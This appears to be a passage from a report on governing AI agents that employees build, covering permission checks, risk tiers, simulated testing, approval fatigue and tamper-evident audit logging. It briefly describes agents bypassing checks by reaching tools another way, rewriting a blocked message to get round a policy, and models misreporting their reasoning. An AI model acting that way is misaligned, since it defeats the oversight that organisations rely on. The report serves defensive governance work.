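| AgentBound | Rules apply where the agent connects to a tool's server | Someone writes rules for each server |

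The main disagreement is over where to check an agent's actions. A check close to the model can use the user's request and the steps so far, but an agent may bypass it by reaching a tool another way. A check in the target system is much harder to bypass, but that system often receives little more than a name and a requested operation. Surapani and colleagues recommend checks at several layers, with fresh human approval for payments, deletions and other serious actions. The big cloud platforms already control which kinds of operation an agent may call, but they don't check whether a particular call serves the task the user set.

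PAuth seems the most natural fit for makers who can't program, since they already describe their agents in plain language. But the clerk's description, "answer questions about pay", arguably covers the salary file. Progent would let an expert exclude that file precisely, but the firm would need an expert available for each agent.

There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Surapani and colleagues call the token proposals early and say the field has no agreed criteria for judging least-privilege systems. They want evaluations to count wrongful refusals as well as attacks prevented. At the Pentagon, which has 180,000 sessions a week, wrongly interrupting 1% of them would mean 1,800 complaints or workarounds a week.

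### Work on standards at NIST

Much of the official work on agent identity is at NIST. Its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed in February to test existing standards on agents inside organisations. The candidates include OAuth, which governs delegated tokens, SPIFFE, which gives running software an identity, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across systems. The paper also asked the public for answers to the hard questions about the payroll agent: how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to tell whether a user may see an answer assembled from several sources.

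The proposal excluded systems that only retrieve documents and answer from them. This keeps the project manageable, but many employee-built agents may do little more than that. The payroll agent could be out of scope, even though it disclosed the salary file.

More than 600 responses followed, and in October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have a distinct identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. In mid-November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments and offered no practice guide. ("SI"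 is super intelligence, the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

A firm can fix the payroll agent without waiting for the guide, because it controls the agent, the accounts and the file system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this singular governance in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government. Common standards matter more when agents deal with other organisations' agents, because no single administrator can set the rules for both sides.

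### What separate identities cost

At the rate the Pentagon was creating agents in the spring, giving each one its own account would have added 20,000 accounts a week, many of them for abandoned trials. Some systems accept only accounts that resemble a person's, so Microsoft lets an agent have a second account of that kind for those systems.

The permissions take more work than the accounts. Suppose 100,000 agents have three grants each, and a reviewer needs five minutes to decide whether one is still justified. Reviewing them all once takes

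$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 3 \times 5 \text{ minutes}}{60} = 25{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

or twelve and a half people working 2,000 hours a year. Quarterly reviews would take 50 people. Surapani and colleagues would also have someone approve an agent again whenever it gains a tool, which adds to the total.

Shared templates, called blueprints, reduce the review work but weaken least privilege. If the 100,000 agents came from 500 blueprints with three grants each, a full review would take only 125 hours. But a grant on a blueprint can reach every agent made from it, an average of 200. If an administrator adds access to the payroll folder to a blueprint because one agent needs it, the other 199 may get it too. Compass Security found that these inherited permissions don't appear on an agent's own entry in Microsoft's directory, so a reviewer who checks only that entry will miss them.

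Few people understand both what an agent is for and what its permissions allow. The clerk knows her agent's job but has no reason to know what "Group.Read.All" allows, while an administrator understands the permission but not the job. Microsoft blocks some dangerous permissions for agents, but Compass Security could assign 944 of the 1,041 it tried, including one with much the same effect as a blocked one. Most of the 944 may be harmless, and the tests didn't measure how often organisations grant the others, but the results show that the block list can't replace an informed decision. Recording who is responsible for an agent also doesn't ensure that this person can correct a mistake. Microsoft's system lists an agent's sponsor as accountable for it, but in the same tests the sponsor could do nothing to the agent except add more sponsors.

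Asking people to approve each use of a permission risks the consent fatigue that NIST warns of, in which users who see too many requests click "allow" without reading them. The supervisor would probably approve a request to "access payroll files" because he wants his answer.

A firm can avoid most of the review work by giving every agent an identifier but few agents standing access. The token carries the agent's identifier beside the user's name, so the log records both. The agent uses the user's access, within limits set on the agent's blueprint. Only agents that run unattended need their own permissions. If one in fifty agents ran unattended, again a hypothetical share, 100,000 agents would have 6,000 such permissions in total, and an annual review would take 500 hours, a quarter of one person's working year.

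## Reviewing agents whose makers cannot program

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but somebody still has to decide whether a payroll clerk's agent should have access to the salary file. The clerk may not realise that it has access. Examining every agent by hand is impractical, so an organisation has to sort them by risk and have its reviewers examine only those most likely to do harm.

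### Microsoft's four tiers

Powers and colleagues describe how Microsoft's IT department sorts its agents. A green agent gets automatic approval. A yellow agent goes out to users while a reviewer looks at it, and an amber one must wait for the reviewer's approval. A red agent needs a high-risk exception, which presumably means it is blocked unless someone senior accepts the risk.

Six groups of questions determine the tier:

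- **Data:** how sensitive the information is, where it is stored and whether it includes customers' content.
- **Actions:** whether the agent only reads or also writes, whether it acts outside the company's own systems, and how much it does by itself.
- **Identity:** who owns the agent, how far its permissions reach, and whether it runs with the user's access or the maker's.
- **Security:** whether the publisher is trustworthy, how the agent signs in, and whether administrators can detect and block it.
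- **Compliance:** whether the agent needs legal, privacy or regulatory review.
- **Responsible AI:** whether the use is sensitive or external, and whether anything about it calls for human review.

The slides give no rule for turning the answers into a colour, so the tiers in this table are an interpretation.

| | Action-list agent | Payroll agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | One folder of meeting notes | Pay calendar, tax forms, salary file | Invoices, ledger, suppliers' details |
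| Actions | Drafts an email for a person to send | Reads and answers | Updates the ledger and emails suppliers, on a schedule |
| Identity | The user's access | The maker's access | Its own account |
| Audience | Nine colleagues | The whole firm | Nobody starts it; suppliers get the results |
| Likely tier | Green | Amber | Red |

A single setting can move an agent to another tier. If the clerk switches the payroll agent to the user's access and moves the calendar and forms to an open folder, that agent becomes about as safe as the action-list agent. If the budget analyst shares her action-list agent with a department of 500, the agent probably moves to the yellow tier, because a mistake would affect many more people.

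Yellow makes sense only when the harm is reversible. An agent that runs 40 times a day and waits five working days for review will have run 200 times before anyone looks at it. That may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a clumsy summary, but not if the agent could reveal supervisors' salaries to warehouse staff, because that disclosure can't be undone.

Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* says that agents built with the company's two simplest tools need no review because they only retrieve information. According to the guide, these agents' access is tied to their creators', so Microsoft's existing data controls can prevent overexposure. The payroll agent is a counterexample, but the risk is lower with Microsoft's simplest tools because they reach a limited range of data.

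Agents meant for Microsoft's company-wide catalogue go through security, privacy, accessibility and responsible-AI reviews. Some also need local approval. European works councils, which represent employees, reviewed Microsoft's agent for HR and IT questions because it can access sensitive personal information.

When thousands of new agents arrive each week, most answers to review questions have to come from the agents' settings, because a payroll clerk can't be expected to describe her agent's sign-in method on a form. In April 2026, Microsoft's IT department was still using custom tools to gauge how complex an agent was and to handle submissions.

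### Limits set before anyone builds

An organisation can also make some dangerous agents impossible to build. Microsoft gives its employees two kinds of workspace. A personal workspace has a single owner and needs no formal request. It offers most of Microsoft's own connectors but blocks certain actions. Employees can request a shared development workspace, which allows more connectors but brings additional policies and compliance reviews.

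If the analyst's personal workspace blocks the "send" action in the mail connector, her agent can draft messages but not send them. This holds however badly she words its instructions, so nobody has to review the agent to confirm it.

Microsoft also ties connectors to the sensitivity labels on data, so that information marked confidential or higher can go only to destinations the company trusts. A workspace's administrator sets a default label for everything in it, so employees don't have to label each file. But a salary file in a folder with the default label "general" gets no extra protection until someone corrects the label or an automatic scan detects the contents.

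According to Microsoft's guide, employees can share an agent from a personal workspace by link with up to ten people. The slides by Powers and colleagues list personal workspaces as "no sharing", though this may refer to the workspace itself and not the agents in it. The cap limits how many people a bad agent can affect, but not which people. It may also encourage copying. A team of thirty could end up with three versions of one agent, and a correction to one wouldn't reach the others.

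The guide is inconsistent about who may use the more powerful tools. It describes guardrails that restrict less technical employees to agents that retrieve information, but it lists the full version of Copilot Studio, which builds agents that complete tasks, as suitable "for all roles". So the actual limits on a non-programmer at Microsoft are probably the workspace and the sharing cap. Microsoft recommends that other companies let everyone experiment with simple agents while a small number of trusted creators try the stronger tools under close supervision.

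### Testing with simulated tasks

Automated tests run an agent on invented tasks before real users depend on it. The testing software replaces the mail or payroll system with a harmless copy, simulates the user and checks the agent's behaviour against written rules.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) presents a way to test agents for banks, insurers and hospitals before they are deployed. It starts with a formal description of what the agent may do, which subjects it covers, what must never happen, which regulations apply and how much the agent may do without a person. Software then turns each regulation into at least two tasks, one in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should notice a violation. If a rule contains a number, the software adds tasks on either side of it. For a US rule that banks must report transactions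 above $10,000, it would add one task with a transaction just below that amount and another with a transaction just above it. A second language model grades the responses. An agent that passes at least 95% of its tasks is approved, one that passes between 80% and 95% goes to a person for review, and one that passes less than 80% is blocked.

For the payroll agent, the rule might be that employees can see only their own pay. In one task an employee asks when she will be paid, and in the other a supervisor asks what his colleagues earn. The software has to sign in as someone who, like the supervisor, is not allowed to see those salaries. If the clerk ran the test under her own name, the agent could show her the salaries without breaking any rule, because she is allowed to see them.

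Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 tasks in four different ways and compared them with 125 requirements from laws and regulations.

- **Coverage of the rules:** the best method, which used a structured rulebook, tested 48% of the requirements. A method based on imagined types of user tested 33%. Giving the language model only the agent's role and industry tested 41%, and the gap between that and the best method could be due to chance.
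- **Planted faults:** the researchers put 25 faults into agents, such as a wrong threshold. Depending on the method, 55–64% of the faults had a task that should have exposed them, but only 40–57% came to light when the tasks ran.

Every method missed at least 43% of the planted faults. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform in the study, and the same author designed both the rulebook and the list of requirements. In the main experiment, one language model both wrote the tasks and graded the results. These arrangements would tend to inflate the results, so the modest figures are more believable. No agent in the study reached the 95% pass mark, and the software that would block failing agents is still a proposed design.

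The paper also describes a real case at a Vietnamese bank, which ran an agent that checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list, without letting it affect real decisions. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because one of its settings dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The simulated tests exposed this setting, which a maker who tried the agent on a handful of familiar customers could easily have missed.

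### After an agent passes

A pass rate counts all failures equally. Each task set in the study had 30 tasks, so an agent could fail one and still score 96.7%, even if that failure was revealing everyone's salary. A rule that must never be broken therefore needs a separate pass mark.

Luck also plays a part, because a language model can respond differently to the same task. Suppose an agent fails any given task 10% of the time. If the tasks are independent, its chance of failing no more than one in 30 is

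$$0.9^{30} + 30 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{29} \approx 0.18$$

or nearly one in five. A maker who resubmits the unchanged agent up to five times has about a 64% chance of getting it through. An organisation should therefore count the failed attempts and not just keep the last result.

Even a perfect score is weak evidence when the test is short. An agent that passes all 30 tasks in a test could still have a failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 tasks without a failure. Even at a 1% failure rate, an agent that runs 500 times a week will fail about five times a week. These calculations assume that the tasks resemble real use, but users ask things that no tester thought of, and colleagues add new files to folders the agent can read. Microsoft accepts that controls before release aren't enough without monitoring and audit trails afterwards.

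Approval also applies only to the version that passed. New instructions can turn "summarise the notes" into "rank the team by missed deadlines" without changing any permissions. A new connector lets the agent reach another system, and a wider audience lets more people see what the agent reads. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions, even though neither the maker nor the owner has changed the agent.

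Tuan and Sanyal propose a signed certificate that becomes invalid after any change to the agent's code, its model or the rulebook. For an agent made in a no-code builder, the "code" would have to include its instructions and connector settings. A change in who can use the agent doesn't invalidate the certificate, so the clerk could get one for a private agent and then share the agent with the whole firm.

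Full human reviews after every change would be impractical. If a supplier replaced the model behind 100,000 agents, reviewing each one for half an hour would take 50,000 hours, or 25 people working for a year. The organisation could instead rerun the automated tests and send reviewers only the agents whose results got worse. When makers edit an agent, software could recalculate its tier and alert a reviewer only if the tier rises. Changes to the organisation's own rules matter too, because in Microsoft's experience professionally built agents tend to fall out of compliance when new policies, metrics or deadlines are introduced.

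### What makers can judge for themselves

The clerk knows better than any reviewer whether an answer about pay dates is right, which form a new starter needs and who should see the result. She is much less likely to know what her agent could do with a request she hasn't thought of. Similarly, Aisha Hasan, a product manager at Microsoft, said that AI makes employees with little or no technical background more productive, but also makes risky things faster and easier to do.

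Office workers have built their own software before, mostly as spreadsheets, and researchers have studied their mistakes for decades. Much of the evidence comes from Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii. *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (2010) reports his summary of seven audits covering 88 working spreadsheets. The examiners, typically from outside the organisation, found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. On average, 5.2% of formula cells were wrong.

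Small error rates add up because a spreadsheet contains many formulas. If a proportion *p* of its *n* different formulas are wrong, *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives the chance that it contains at least one error as

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 100 formulas and an error rate of 2%, the chance is 87%.

The 94% figure calls for some caution. Auditors found errors in only 24% of the 367 spreadsheets covered by *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), though most of the older audits used methods that were likely to miss most errors. The newer audits found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets. Auditors may also have chosen spreadsheets that already looked suspicious, or important ones that people had checked more carefully than usual. Most errors are not disasters. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that two professional auditors independently gave figures suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets had a "show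 stopper".

*Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) cites a comparison that found no significant difference in error rates among undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet experience and business students with at least 250 hours of it. If agents are similar, having built a few would be a poor reason to exempt someone's agents from review.

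An agent has fewer settings than a spreadsheet has formulas. If a maker chooses eight settings for data, connectors and sharing, and gets each wrong 2% of the time, about 15% of agents will have at least one wrong setting, or about 15,000 in a population of 100,000. The 2% figure comes from spreadsheets, and the rate for agents could be quite different. An auditor can also inspect a spreadsheet's formulas one by one, but an agent chooses its steps again in each session.

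Later tools for automating simple tasks had similar problems. IFTTT is a service that lets people write rules such as "if the smoke alarm sounds, turn off the oven". Research cited in *InstructableCrowd* (2019) found that IFTTT users sometimes misunderstood what a trigger or an action did, which led to faulty rules. *Decoupled-IFTTT* (2017) examined a security risk that users could be unaware of even if their rules were correct. The service held access tokens for millions of users' accounts, so an attacker who broke into it could control their devices and data.

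Programmers also struggle to judge what an AI tool has done. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners and found that they often understood agents mainly through what they could see. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research finding that some programmers check AI-written code only by asking the model to explain it, even though the explanation may be wrong. A clerk who asks the builder's chatbot whether her agent is safe relies on the same kind of check.

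### How people answer permission requests

An organisation can make an agent ask for approval before each important action instead of reviewing the agent in advance. The drawback is consent fatigue, also called approval fatigue, which NIST warns about.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the idea on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond them. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model handled some actions and passed the rest to the participants. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing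 information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The people who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the excessive actions, and those helped by the model blocked 54%. The model had correctly passed all seven excessive actions to them, so a person approved every one that went ahead. The people who set their own rules blocked only 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. They felt about as much in control as the others.

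Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant welcomed it. Between 84% and 100% of those asked let the assistant phone the airport, which may have seemed helpful. No real money or messages were at stake. Yan also added participants to the rule-setting group after the initial random assignment, and the difference between that group and the group helped by the model was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The study provides stronger evidence that people approve unnecessary actions than that setting rules makes them more careless.

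Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This could be sensible, since most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested how people respond to dangerous ones. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

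Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published the comparison to support making that checker the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, though the safety data cover only the programming agent.

Users also cannot judge some requests from what they show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them users had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that didn't explain what the command would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. A request to share a folder looks harmless unless the user knows the agent copied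 the salary file into it two steps earlier.

It may work better for agents to ask for approval less often, and about bigger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans because they are clumsy rather than dangerous, but they appear to read them. Agents can also be confined to a sandbox, an isolated area where they can act without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut the number of requests by 84%, and adds that the protection depends on somebody configuring the sandbox correctly.

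An organisation's own reviewers can tire in the same way as they work through a queue of similar agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, training them to spot likely errors and assigning work to people who know the subject. A manager could also occasionally add agents with known faults to the queue, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command, to measure how many the reviewers catch.

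### Open building or gates

Supporters of open building argue that employees who can't get an approved tool will find another one. Express Computer reported Gartner's warning that restricting AI can push staff toward unapproved tools that are harder to monitor. An agent made in the company's own builder at least appears in a registry, and an administrator can switch it off. The survey found that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents, but this figure doesn't show that bans are the cause, because it doesn't compare companies that ban agents with companies that allow them.

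The argument for gates is that makers can't see many of the risks and that approval requests at the moment of action are a weak safeguard. The spreadsheet audits and the experiments by Yan and Anthropic support this. But this evidence doesn't show that a gate would catch the bad agents, and the simulated tests missed many of the planted faults. Gartner also found that only 13% of organisations thought they had the right governance for agents, so many gates may be written into policy but seldom enforced.

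The disagreement depends largely on how many makers would go elsewhere. Suppose review halves the harm from an average agent, while an agent built on an unapproved tool does twice as much harm as an unreviewed one inside the company. If a share *s* of makers respond to the gate by using unapproved tools, the gate reduces total harm when

$$2s + 0.5(1-s) < 1$$

which means when *s* is less than one third. If unapproved agents are four times as harmful, the limit falls to one in seven. This leaves out makers who give up, which makes gates look worse than they are, and the useful work lost while agents wait, which makes them look better.

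Microsoft's tiers are a compromise that should keep *s* low, since most employees can build something useful without waiting and only the makers of riskier agents have to pass a gate. Those makers may also be the most determined to get around it. A company could find out by checking the tools of a random sample of employees before introducing a gate and again a few months later.

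## Audit logs: what is recorded and whether it can be trusted

Anyone who wants to know what a deployed agent did depends on what the surrounding software recorded at the time. Running the agent again is a poor substitute, because the model may choose different steps. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three.

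### From a debugging log to an audit record

The payroll agent described earlier used the clerk's access to show a warehouse supervisor his colleagues' salaries. Most software keeps a debugging log, which developers use to find faults. For the search that exposed the salaries, it might contain one line:

`12:42:07 search_files OK 214 ms`

A developer can see from this that the search worked and took about a fifth of a second, but an investigator can't see who requested it, whose access the agent used or which file the agent opened. Developers may also change the format of a debugging log, delete old entries or switch it off when the system is busy.

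An audit record is a structured entry that an organisation keeps as evidence. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, insists that this is more than an ordinary log with a compliance label, because auditors, regulators and incident responders have to be able to rely on it. (Tallam works for Kamiwaza, an AI vendor.) An audit record of the same search might look like this:

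| Field | Entry | What is unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event and time | E-88213; 14 May, 12:42:07 | The order of events |
| Session | S-5512 | Which other actions served the same request |
| Agent and version | Payroll agent, version 6 | Whether its settings have changed since |
| User | The warehouse supervisor | Who asked |
| Authority | The clerk's access (maker credentials) | Why the file system allowed the search |
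| Tool | File search in the payroll folder | How the agent reached the data |
| Parameters | "supervisor pay" | What the agent was looking for |
| Data touched | Salary file, version 19, six rows | Whose salaries leaked |
| Result | Rows returned to the model | Whether the search succeeded |
| Approval | None required | Whether a person had a chance to stop it |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actions that a log covers from those that an investigator can recover from it. The debugging line covers the search because it proves that one took place, but nobody could reconstruct the leak from it.

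A single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the firm lets agents read salaries only with a payroll manager's approval. If the records have no approval field, an investigator can't tell whether any search broke the rule, however many records there are. Entering "none required" when a search needs no approval is clearer than leaving the field blank, since a blank could also mean that nobody approved the search or that the software failed to record the approval.

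The log should also record failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log records only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way round the policy.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly record inputs, results and timings, but less often the permissions behind an action. Software can observe a file search directly, but recording the permission behind it takes an extra step. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents leave enough evidence for governance, points out that even strict rules for blocking dangerous actions don't later show who approved an action, which identity the agent used or which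 policy was in force.

### Matching records from different systems

The facts in the table come from separate systems. The agent builder records the supervisor's name and question, the identity system records which access token it issued, and the file system logs a read under the clerk's name. Shared identifiers link these records. The builder creates the session number S-5512 when the supervisor opens the agent, and the identity system stores that number with the token. If the file system records the token's identifier beside each read, an investigator can work back from the salary file to the token, the session and the supervisor. If one system leaves out its identifier, she has to match the records by time instead.

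OpenTelemetry is an open standard for this kind of record. It describes a run as a trace made up of spans, one for each operation, such as a call to the model or a file search. Each span includes its own ID, the trace's ID and the ID of the span that started it, so software can rebuild the run as a tree. Several open-source tools for monitoring agents build on the standard, including OpenInference and OpenLLMetry.

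OpenTelemetry's format for generative AI includes timestamps, the role of each component and identifiers for tool calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists what the format leaves out, including how trustworthy and sensitive each piece of text is and how many times an agent has used an approval. The count of uses matters because an agent that retries a payment after a crash may use one approval twice.

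Wang and colleagues stress that a shared format also doesn't guarantee a shared meaning. One product might record "message sent" when the agent hands an email to the mail system, while another might record it when the mail system accepts the email. If a firm combines their logs, its count of sent emails will mix these two events.

Sometimes the identifiers exist but are easy to misread. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined the files that OpenClaw leaves on a user's computer. When one OpenClaw agent starts another, the first agent's instructions appear in the second's transcript as if a user had typed them. An investigator has to link the two sessions to find out that the instructions came from an agent.

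Makers can create further gaps by adding connectors, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools and data. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, warn that MCP lets people link systems without an engineer, and that nothing validates or traces the data that then flows between them. They work for companies that sell products in this area and so may benefit from the warning, but the budget analyst could easily create such a link by adding a second connector to her agent.

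### Detecting changes to the log

A log is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the log is append-only, which means it accepts new entries but doesn't allow deletion or reordering. The third level adds a hash chain, and the fourth adds digital signatures, which outsiders can check without relying on the original system.

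A hash is a short fingerprint that a formula calculates from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two end to end, and $H$ is the hash function.

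Suppose the log has 1,000 records and the salary search is number 400. Somebody changes the user in that record from "warehouse supervisor" to "payroll manager". The altered record no longer produces the stored $h_{400}$, so an auditor who recalculates the chain finds the first mismatch at record 400. To make the chain consistent again, somebody would have to replace every hash from $h_{400}$ to $h_{1000}$, because each hash goes into the calculation of the next.

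An administrator who can rewrite the whole log can get around this by recalculating all 601 hashes, which takes a computer a fraction of a second and makes the chain consistent again. He could also delete the last ten records, leaving a valid chain of 990. An auditor can detect either change if she has a copy of $h_{1000}$ that the administrator can't alter, because the last hash in the altered log won't match it.

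How much he can delete unnoticed depends on how often the firm copies the latest hash elsewhere. If a session produces 40 events, counting calls to the model, tool calls, results and checks, the Pentagon's 180,000 sessions a week produce

$$180{,}000 \times 40 = 7{,}200{,}000 \text{ events}$$

or about 43,000 an hour. (The 40 is an assumption.) With hourly copies, somebody could remove up to an hour's events without leaving a trace. Copying the hash every minute cuts that to about 700, and since a typical hash is only 32 bytes long, the copies take up almost no space.

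Tamper-evident logging also adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that checking each action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds, or about a third of a second over 40 events. Even so, only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident protection. Shah and Kathrotia's design assumes that whoever runs the log will not rewrite it. When a firm investigates its own agents, the person running the log may be on its staff, so an outside party should hold the copied hashes.

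### Actions that never reached the log

A hash chain protects only the events the software logged. If a payroll agent reads a salary file through a connector that keeps no log, the chain stays intact even though the read is missing from it.

In *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025), the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could give a user information from a file without recording the access in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025 but, by Korman's account, had no plans to notify customers. The fix couldn't restore missing entries, so an organisation that used Copilot before then can't treat the lack of a log entry as proof that nobody read a particular file through it.

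Comparing logs from different systems can reveal some missing actions. If the file system shows 41 reads by an agent's account and the agent's own log shows 40, one read needs an explanation. In OpenClaw, a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the session transcript may mean that someone edited the transcript. A crash or a full disk could also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch warrants investigation but doesn't prove tampering.

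The comparison works best when the agent has its own account. If the agent uses its maker's credentials, the file system's log mixes the agent's reads with the clerk's, so a difference of one proves nothing. Some tools instead monitor agents from outside, at the operating system or at a gateway that all requests pass through. Wang and colleagues note that these tools can capture actions the agent's own logging misses, but they usually have less information about which agent or request caused an action.

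### How much to keep

The size of a log depends mostly on whether it includes the text that the agent read and wrote. A record with the fields in the table might take up 2 KB. With the full instructions, documents and answers, it might take up 100 KB. Both sizes are assumptions, and for the Pentagon's weekly events they give

$$7{,}200{,}000 \times 2\text{ KB} = 14.4\text{ GB}$$

$$7{,}200{,}000 \times 100\text{ KB} = 720\text{ GB}$$

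The yearly totals are about 750 GB and 37 TB. Records in Shah and Kathrotia's system were smaller still, averaging 524 bytes, which would come to less than 4 GB a week. Agents that operate a screen need far more storage, because a thousand archived screenshots can take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes.

Storage alone is affordable for a large organisation. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, 37 TB costs about $750 a month. Making the text searchable would cost more, and the organisation also has to protect the text.

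One way to reduce volume is sampling. Keeping 1% of sessions is enough to estimate how long the average search takes, but it gives an investigator only a 1% chance of finding the session in which the supervisor saw the salaries. If the same leak happened in 69 sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is still only

$$1 - 0.99^{69} \approx 0.50$$

Sampling individual events is even worse. If the software keeps each event with 90% probability, only about 1.5% of 40-event sessions are recorded in full ($0.9^{40} \approx 0.015$). An organisation can avoid both problems by keeping a short record of every action and sampling only the full text. It could also keep the full text of every session in which an agent changed something or hit an error.

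Retention can follow the same split. Keeping short records for a year and full text for 30 days would take about 3.8 TB, a tenth of the space needed to keep full text for a year. The full-text period should reflect how long problems take to surface. If suppliers complain about the invoice agent after 60 days, a 30-day limit means the text will be gone. Some agents save notes in one session for use in later ones. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the text a note came from for as long as the agent keeps the note, because otherwise nobody can trace a false "fact" to its source. The law may also set a minimum retention period.

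Short records can refer to content without copying it. The record of the salary search might hold a pointer to version 19 of the file and a hash of the six rows. If the file system later deletes version 19, the pointer no longer works. The hash can still confirm that a backup copy is genuine, but nobody can recover the rows from the hash. Screenshots of a changing web page have to be saved when the agent views it, since the page may never look the same again.

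### Personal data in the logs

A full log of the payroll agent would contain the salaries it disclosed, so the firm would have a second copy of part of its salary file, perhaps in a system that every IT engineer can search. It would also contain the supervisor's question, which he might not want his manager to read. Other employees could reveal an illness or a pregnancy by asking an HR agent about leave.

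Agents also handle personal data that never appears in their answers. The AgentLeak study (Wang et al.) found sensitive information in messages between agents even when the final output contained none. Logging those messages helps investigators trace a leak but creates another copy of the data.

If a log stores an ordinary hash in place of a salary, the salary is easy to recover because there are few possible values. Somebody who knows that it is a whole number of dollars below $200,000 can calculate all 200,000 hashes in about a second and look for the match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. They also suggest keeping any full text that reviewers need in a separate store that is encrypted or open to only a few people.

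Separate storage also makes deletion possible. Removing a salary from inside a chained record would break the chain. If the record contains only a keyed hash of the salary and a pointer to it, the firm can delete the salary and leave the chain intact.

### Logs that makers and users can read

Most of the tools Wang and colleagues list are for developers, but the clerk is the person most likely to notice that her agent should never have opened the salary file. She couldn't do much with a tree of spans. A weekly message such as "Your agent opened the salary file 14 times" would probably have alerted her within days of sharing the agent.

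The supervisor could see a similar line after his own session: "Searched the payroll folder using the payroll clerk's access. Opened the salary file." He would then know the answer came from a file he wasn't supposed to see, and could report it.

Makers shouldn't see the full record, though. The clerk needs to know which files her agent opens and which requests fail, but not her colleagues' names or questions. Removing names protects privacy less in a small group, because if only nine people use an agent, its maker can often guess who asked about parental leave. Investigators may need the full record, and the firm should log their access to it too.

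The safest way to write these messages is to fill fixed templates with fields from the audit record. A language model could write smoother summaries but might add claims that the record doesn't support.

### An agent's stated reasons as evidence

Many agents write out a plan or explanation before they act, and the software can save it. The payroll agent might have written, "The user wants to compare his pay with other supervisors', so I will look up their salaries." An investigator could then see that the agent had probably understood the request and had not treated salaries as off limits. But the model generated that explanation, and it may not reflect what led to the search. Shah and Kathrotia have the surrounding software write the audit records because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

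Other explanations are produced after the event. Wang and colleagues describe a tool called Watson, which reconstructs an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The reconstruction can give an investigator ideas to check, but it is an inference, and a report should label it as one.

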